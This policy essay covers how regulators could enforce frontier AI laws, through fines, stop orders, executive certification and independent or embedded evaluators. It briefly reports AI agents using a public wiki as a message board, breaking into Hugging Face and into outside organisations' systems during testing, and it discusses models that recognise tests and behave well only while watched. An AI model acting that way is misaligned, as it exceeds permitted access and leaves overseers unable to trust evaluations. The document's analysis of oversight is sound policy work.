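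The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. More than 30 companies received requests, mostly ones that weren't already in informal contact with the office, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

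OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. On 11 September, a journalist then asked the Commission what it could do about such incidents. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not publicly mentioned a recall in connection with a specific incident before, and considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable.

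OpenAI and Anthropic had by then voluntarily given the AI Office documents. The office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The office asked about OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and about an Anthropic model that got into the systems of three outside organisations during testing. In November, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Three civil society groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to go further if necessary, up to removing models from the market and fining developers.

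As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened a formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that the Commission was preparing to do so in December or January, but the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Any case will have to address the Act's research exemption. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and lawyers argue that this covers both incidents. But Article 55 also requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development. The Commission could argue that a company with models already on the market must manage the dangers of building the next one. That reading fits Article 55 better, but the definition is more specific,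 so the Commission could lose. If it does, its fines and recalls won't apply to accidents during testing unless the EU changes the law.

The Commission has gone four months without opening a formal case, but that doesn't show it is weak. It has already made two leading developers answer questions about how they contain their models, and the procedural regulation gives it five years from a breach to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. But slow enforcement weakens deterrence, because a frontier model could be obsolete before its developer is fined. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and first fined it two years later.

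### Stop orders and recalls

A stop order works faster than a fine, and officials don't have to calculate the right amount. Suppose the Commission discovers that a developer skipped the $1 billion test and keeps the model off the market until the test is done. The developer saves nothing, because it has to pay for the test anyway. If the interruption lasts two months, the developer also loses about $0.33 billion of the $2 billion the release would earn over a year.

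If a developer pays no damages, the order alone deters it only when the chance of getting caught is above 75%. Adding the $1.5 billion fine lowers the required chance to 35%. The combination deters much better than the fine alone because a developer that is only fined keeps its savings.

A stop order also prevents harm directly. If the expected harm from an unfixable model with a 2% risk is spread evenly over a year, leaving it on the market for 30 days causes about $0.82 billion in expected harm, while stopping a harmless model for 30 days costs $0.16 billion. Officials should therefore be able to act on fairly weak evidence at first, as the EU's procedure allows, as long as a court reviews the order quickly.

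Governments can block a model quickly. Cornelißen cites the US government's blocks on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June as an example of how suddenly a model can become unavailable. But officials could misuse a power to stop any model within hours, for instance to punish a company that had criticised the president. The law should make them name the danger, give their evidence to a judge and say what the developer must do to get the order lifted.

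A recall after months on the market is a less convincing threat, because developers know officials would hesitate to disrupt the hospitals and banks that depend on the model. Narrower orders are more believable, such as requiring the developer to disable one dangerous function, stop accepting new customers or limit the model to users with verified identities. Neither kind of order works on open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

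A late order also lets the developer keep what it has already earned. If officials stop the $2 billion release halfway through the year, the developer keeps $1 billion. A court should be able to take those profits too, as California is asking a court to do in its suit against OpenAI.

### Fines that grow every day

Daily fines would fix the weakness of a single fine when a developer refuses to obey. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments but sets no rate for them, so it is doubtful whether the Commission can fine AI developers by the day. The Digital Services Act allows daily fines of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For a developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be about $6.8 million a day. The unfixable model earns about $5.5 million a day, so at that rate the developer would lose money by keeping it on the market.

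The daily fine works because the breach is already known. It does little to deter a developer that expects nobody to discover a skipped test, unless the law counts the days from the breach rather than from the Commission's decision. It would also fail to deter a start-up, since one with a turnover of $100 million would pay less than $14,000 a day. A legislature could set a minimum fine based on the company's spending on computing power, which a well-funded start-up cannot easily hide.

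### Taking away the licence

If a developer needs a licence to operate, losing it costs far more than any fine in the four laws. If the developer with a $50 billion turnover had to withdraw all its models for three months while most of its costs continued, it would lose up to $12.5 billion. Even an 8% chance of losing its licence for that long would make the $1 billion test worth running.

None of the four laws goes this far. New York's comes closest, because it bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a statement and pay a fee towards the regulator's costs. But the statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, so it doesn't show whether a developer's models are safe. The financial services regulator can write further rules for the act, including new reporting duties, but it would probably need a new law to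 refuse a developer on safety grounds.

Taking away a company's licence punishes many people who did nothing wrong. After a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, the firm gave up its licences to audit public companies and collapsed. Tens of thousands of employees had to find other work, and companies had one fewer large auditor to choose from. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. Closing one of a handful of frontier developers could do similar damage to competition, so a regulator may never dare to revoke its licence.

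Limiting a company's growth can be a better penalty than cutting off its customers. In 2018, after a series of scandals at Wells Fargo, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its existing size until it improved its management. Customers kept their accounts, but the limit lasted until 2025 and the bank lost a great deal of business. An AI regulator could likewise let a developer keep its existing models on the market but approve no new ones until it fixed its testing. This would hurt frontier developers financially because they earn much of their money from new models, and regulators could do it without cutting off hospitals that use the existing ones. It would not be enough if the existing models were also dangerous.

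### Personal liability for executives

A company's executives decide whether to release a model, but its shareholders bear most of any fine. Suppose a chief executive owns 1% of the company and will receive a $50 million bonus if a model comes out on time. A $1.5 billion fine would cost the chief executive about $15 million, so they would gain from breaking the rule even if the company were certain to pay.

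None of the penalties in the four laws falls on executives personally. An early version of SB 1047 would have made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Critics feared that prosecutors would charge people for honest mistakes about a poorly understood technology, and Wiener replaced the criminal penalty with civil ones in August 2024.

Other industries have accepted such penalties. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress made public companies' chief executives and finance chiefs certify their financial reports, with up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying a false one. American food and drug law is harsher in that prosecutors don't have to prove that an executive meant to break the law. In 1975, the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse because he had the authority to correct the problem,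 though his fine was only $250.

The food and drug standard would be a mistake for AI, because an executive who could go to prison for an unforeseen disaster would hold back many useful models, and good candidates might refuse the job. But punishing only executives who knew of a danger rewards those who ask their staff not to tell them about dangers.

A certificate about facts avoids both problems. Before each release, the chief executive would sign a statement that the company had run every required test and sent all the results to the regulator, and that the executive had read them, including the bad ones. Knowingly signing a false statement would be a crime, but making a wrong prediction about the model would not. An executive who had avoided reading the results could not truthfully sign, and the company could not release the model without a signature.

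The law should also stop the company from reimbursing an executive's fine, since otherwise the shareholders would pay it. And it should require the chief executive, or whoever has the final say over release, to sign. If the company could choose who signs, it might pick a safety manager with no power to delay a release.

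## Checking that the tests are real

An executive can truthfully certify that the company ran every required test, even if the tests were too weak to find anything. Someone outside the company has to judge how good the tests were, and that person also needs a reason to be honest.

### Complying on paper

A developer that must test its model but would rather not find dangers can choose an easy test. Suppose it replaces the $1 billion test in the worked example with a $50 million test that finds only 20% of flaws. It saves $950 million, but a clean result lowers the risk of disaster only from 2% to about 1.6%, and release benefits society only if the risk is below 0.4%. An inspector can expose an easy test by running it on a model with known dangers. If the test misses them, a clean result on another model is weak evidence of safety. The rule should make developers show that their tests catch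 known dangers, and let inspectors choose some of the tests.

A developer may also test one version of a model and release another, often without meaning to deceive anyone, because engineers keep improving the model until the last week. To prevent this, the developer could file a digital fingerprint of the version it tested. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model's weights, and it changes if any weight changes. If the model that customers use has a different fingerprint, the developer would have to repeat the tests or show that the change doesn't matter. The developer should also record the settings of the model's filters and tools, which the fingerprint doesn't cover.

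Developers also need to test earlier versions of a model, not only the final one. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that outside testers often used to get a model only shortly before its release. That is too late to catch dangers during internal use, such as those behind the Hugging Face break-in. The argument for earlier testing is right, though Apollo gains from it because it evaluates models for a living and wants to work inside developers.

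Managers will also want testers to finish quickly, since a month's delay costs the developer about $0.17 billion in the worked example. The authority can usually spot a rushed test from the dates, for instance if testers got the model a few days before the launch or were still working when it went on sale. A minimum testing period helps if it starts only when testers have full access. Testers should also list what they didn't have time to finish, and the authority should treat an unfinished test as if it hadn't been done.

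A friendly auditor is harder to detect, because a false clean report looks like a true one. The signs appear only across many reports. The auditor may never find a serious problem, get most of its income from one client, or report results that cluster just inside the legal limit.

### When Gujarat changed who paid its auditors

Auditors' results bunched in this way in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India where many factories must have their pollution audited. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

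Over two years, the economists studied 473 plants, randomly choosing 233 for a new system and leaving the rest under the old one. In the new system, each plant got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a common pool. Engineers repeated a sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

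This is unusually good evidence because the plants that got the new system were chosen at random. Some auditors worked under both systems and were more honest under the new one, so the problem was mainly their incentives, not their character. But the experiment changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

The same incentives exist in AI. Suppose an evaluator earns $20 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years if its report is favourable. An honest but unfavourable report could cost it $100 million. If repeat tests expose one false report in four, the penalty has to exceed $400 million to deter lying, and few evaluators could pay that. If the state assigns evaluators and pays them from a pool, an unfavourable report doesn't lose them future fees, so a much smaller penalty is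 enough.

Pooled payment should carry over to AI easily. Random assignment is harder, because Gujarat had hundreds of plants to assign, while AI has a handful of frontier developers and few evaluators able to test their models. Repeating the measurements is harder still. An engineer can measure the same chimney again and compare the reading with a legal limit, but two competent red teams can honestly reach different conclusions about the same model.

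### What Illinois will require

Illinois will be the first state to make large frontier developers hire outside auditors. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as large, whichever is later. Every year, an auditor with expertise in frontier model safety must check whether the developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor must be independent and free from financial conflicts of interest, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

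The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs. According to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a California bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the audit report must include any material breaches and the reasons for them, the names of the people who did the audit, their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kind of information they reviewed. The lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency. It must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years.

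These requirements are useful, especially the description of methods, which lets other experts notice a weak audit. But the auditor checks compliance, not whether the model is dangerous. Since developers write their own safety frameworks, a developer with a lax framework could get an excellent report. Annual audits will also come too late for many decisions. A developer that releases a model every two months would release about six between audits.

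The developer also still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat. The ban on financial conflicts should exclude an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but an auditor that hopes to be hired again next year has much the same incentive to please the developer. Illinois law already lets the emergency agency charge large developers fees to cover its own costs, so legislators could fix this by extending the fees to pay for auditors whom the agency assigns.

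Other proposals go further in some respects. The Great American AI Act would make large developers hire a federally licensed auditor twice a year to assess whether their safety framework was adequate as well as whether they followed it. The government could suspend or revoke the auditor's licence. Anthropic has proposed that evaluators publish their own reviews of a developer's risk report, including whether its redactions were justified. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that Anthropic also suggested government or pooled funding, to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer.

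Technology trade groups have objected that AI auditing is "virtually non-existent" and lacks agreed standards. That is fair, but companies rarely train auditors before anyone has to hire them. In September 2026, California's governor signed laws to create auditing standards and a register of auditors, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026). Illinois has also given auditors more than a year to prepare.

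### Private auditors, government testers and resident evaluators

A government can rely on private auditors, test models itself, or place evaluators inside AI companies to watch the work as it happens.

| Checker | Main advantage | Main weakness | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private auditor | Can grow quickly and specialise | Wants the developer's business next year | State assignment and pooled pay |
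| Government tester | Has secret information about attackers and no client to please | Too few skilled staff | Higher salaries, paid for by fees on developers |
| Resident evaluator | Sees internal use and early versions of a model | May grow close to the developer's staff, or want a job there | Fixed terms and a waiting period before joining the developer |

A government may have few people to test models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its powers began in August 2026. If between 103 and 306 models pass the EU's computing threshold by the end of 2028, as Kumar and Manning forecast, there would be about three to nine for each of those 36 people. The unit can appoint outside experts, but it still needs enough knowledge to choose them and judge their work.

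Another 200 experts at $300,000 each would cost $60 million a year, only 6% of the price of one $1 billion test. The main obstacle is likely to be finding 200 people who can do the work and are willing to turn down a frontier developer's salary.

More government inspections don't automatically help, either. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a companion experiment in Gujarat, in which the same economists doubled the rate of government inspections at some plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The economists estimated that inspections cut pollution three times as much when the regulator aimed them at plants it suspected as when the same number were assigned at random. An AI authority with few staff should therefore spend most of its time on the models that worry it most, and use a few random checks to find out what it is missing. The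 authority should still assign auditors at random, so that developers can't choose friendly ones.

Independence is a problem for all three kinds of checker because so few people understand frontier models. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, told CalMatters that evaluators had admitted being careful about what they say because "we want them to let us back in". Her account is second-hand, but one would expect this from people who depend on a developer's permission.

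The AI Evaluator Forum published an independence standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. The forum has twelve member organisations and was founded and is chaired by Transluce, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard doesn't cover recent employment at a developer, past consulting or pending job offers, and doesn't expressly prevent a competitor from controlling an evaluator. It also can't stop a developer from using future access as leverage. An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), traces close staff and funding ties between the forum's members, the AI industry and charities linked to effective altruism. These are good reasons to tighten the rules, though they don't show that any particular evaluator has softened a finding.

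### Evaluators inside the developer

Resident evaluators have a precedent in nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at nuclear plants and moves them after at most seven years, so that they don't become too attached to one site. They are federal employees, so the plants can't dismiss them.

AI developers have so far invited private organisations instead. In September 2026, frontier companies promised outside evaluators employee-level access to training, evaluation and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors well chosen but says the agreements give them less access than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. The agreements are progress,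 since no law required them. They also show why a law should define access, since otherwise each developer decides what its promise meant.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's December bill, AB 1, would have California assign evaluators to large frontier developers. Her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) defines these as companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. The companion bill, SB 27, would also require independent checks of developers' monthly reports on how they use their computing power, according to Newsweek. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

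Having the state assign evaluators is the most valuable part of AB 1, because a developer can't replace an evaluator who reports bad results. But an assigned evaluator could still hope for a job at the developer, so the law should require a waiting period of perhaps two years before taking one. The state should also control evaluators' pay and have a second team repeat some of their work, as in Gujarat.

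The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and others, adds some sensible conditions. Evaluators should control what they publish, have no other significant business with the developer and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Each developer should host several evaluating organisations and let them disagree publicly. This last condition would partly replace Gujarat's repeat measurements, because an evaluator that missed something obvious would have to explain why another evaluator found it.

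Resident evaluators also create risks. They could leak trade secrets or dangerous details. A good evaluator may also be tempted to help fix the model, and would then have to judge their own work. The law should let evaluators report a flaw to the engineers but not design the repair.

### Trust but verify

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, explains the approach behind California's existing law. The state trusts developers to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence. Public bodies then verify what the developers say. The report presents this as a way to learn enough to write better rules later, and says California needs a stronger system of evaluation and better reporting of serious incidents.

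Apollo Research proposes a similar method for evaluators who work inside a company. The developer states its safety claims, and the evaluators try to prove or disprove them. For example, if a developer claims to monitor every AI agent it uses internally, an evaluator can look for one that it doesn't monitor. A precise claim like this is much easier to test than whether the company is safe in general.

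Evaluators can check only the claims a developer makes, so a careless developer can make modest claims and meet them all. A law could prevent this by listing the claims that every developer must make, such as how likely its tests are to find a flaw and which internal uses it monitors. With that addition, the approach suits a field where officials don't yet know what the best tests are. It still doesn't replace approval before release, because confirming a danger doesn't stop a developer from releasing the model.

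The later jobs of people who worked on the Carnegie report also show how small this field is. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and Dean Ball, one of its advisers, has joined OpenAI. None of this is improper, but a rule excluding everyone with such ties would leave very few people to do the checking.

### How the FAA lost track of the 737 MAX

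In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed modelling AI regulation on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. The FAA trusts manufacturers' own employees to carry out many safety checks on its behalf. At Boeing, a few dozen officials supervised about 1,500 people who did this work. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated to Boeing 79 of the 87 certification plans for its new 737 MAX.

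The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could automatically push its nose down based on readings from a single sensor. In 2016, Boeing increased the maximum amount MCAS could move part of the tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that Boeing had not sent certification documents detailing this change to the FAA, and that key FAA engineers didn't know about it. False sensor readings set off MCAS before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

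Pressure on the checkers may have contributed. In a 2016 Boeing survey, which a House committee published after the crashes, 39% of the responding employees who worked on the FAA's behalf perceived possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

The MCAS case involved only one type of aircraft, which isn't enough to prove that delegation is a mistake. US passenger airlines had no fatal accidents for more than nine years, until April 2018, while the FAA was delegating much of its work. But the case does show the risk of products changing after a review, and AI models change far more often than aircraft do. With the fingerprint rule, the authority would at least know that a model had changed, and it would then need its own experts to recognise which changes were dangerous.

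Evaluators from outside organisations should be more independent than Boeing's checkers, whose careers depended on the company they were checking. But delegation is riskier for AI in another respect, because an AI authority would lack the decades of crash investigations and the detailed standards that the FAA could compare Boeing's work with. The authority's main advantage is that it could copy a model and run its own tests without building anything, so it would have less excuse than the FAA for relying entirely on the developer.

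### What a good score proves

Even an honest auditor can get a misleading result, because recent models often detect when they are being tested. Apollo Research lists this among the limits of outside testing, and it weakens any rule based on test scores.

If some flawed models recognise a test, the authority can make the wrong decision. Suppose the test would normally find 95% of flaws, but one flawed model in four recognises it and behaves well while being tested. The test then finds only about 71% of flaws. After a clean result, the authority believes the risk of disaster is 0.11% when it is actually about 0.65%, so it approves a model that it should refuse.

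The authority should therefore ask for a margin of safety in the scores and for evidence that doesn't come from tests. Records of how a model has behaved in ordinary internal work are especially useful, as are logs of past incidents and evidence that the developer's monitoring would detect new ones. Resident evaluators can get this evidence more easily than an auditor who visits once a year. But access is not enough, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) points out. A resident evaluator without time to read the logs would learn little more than an evaluator with no access.
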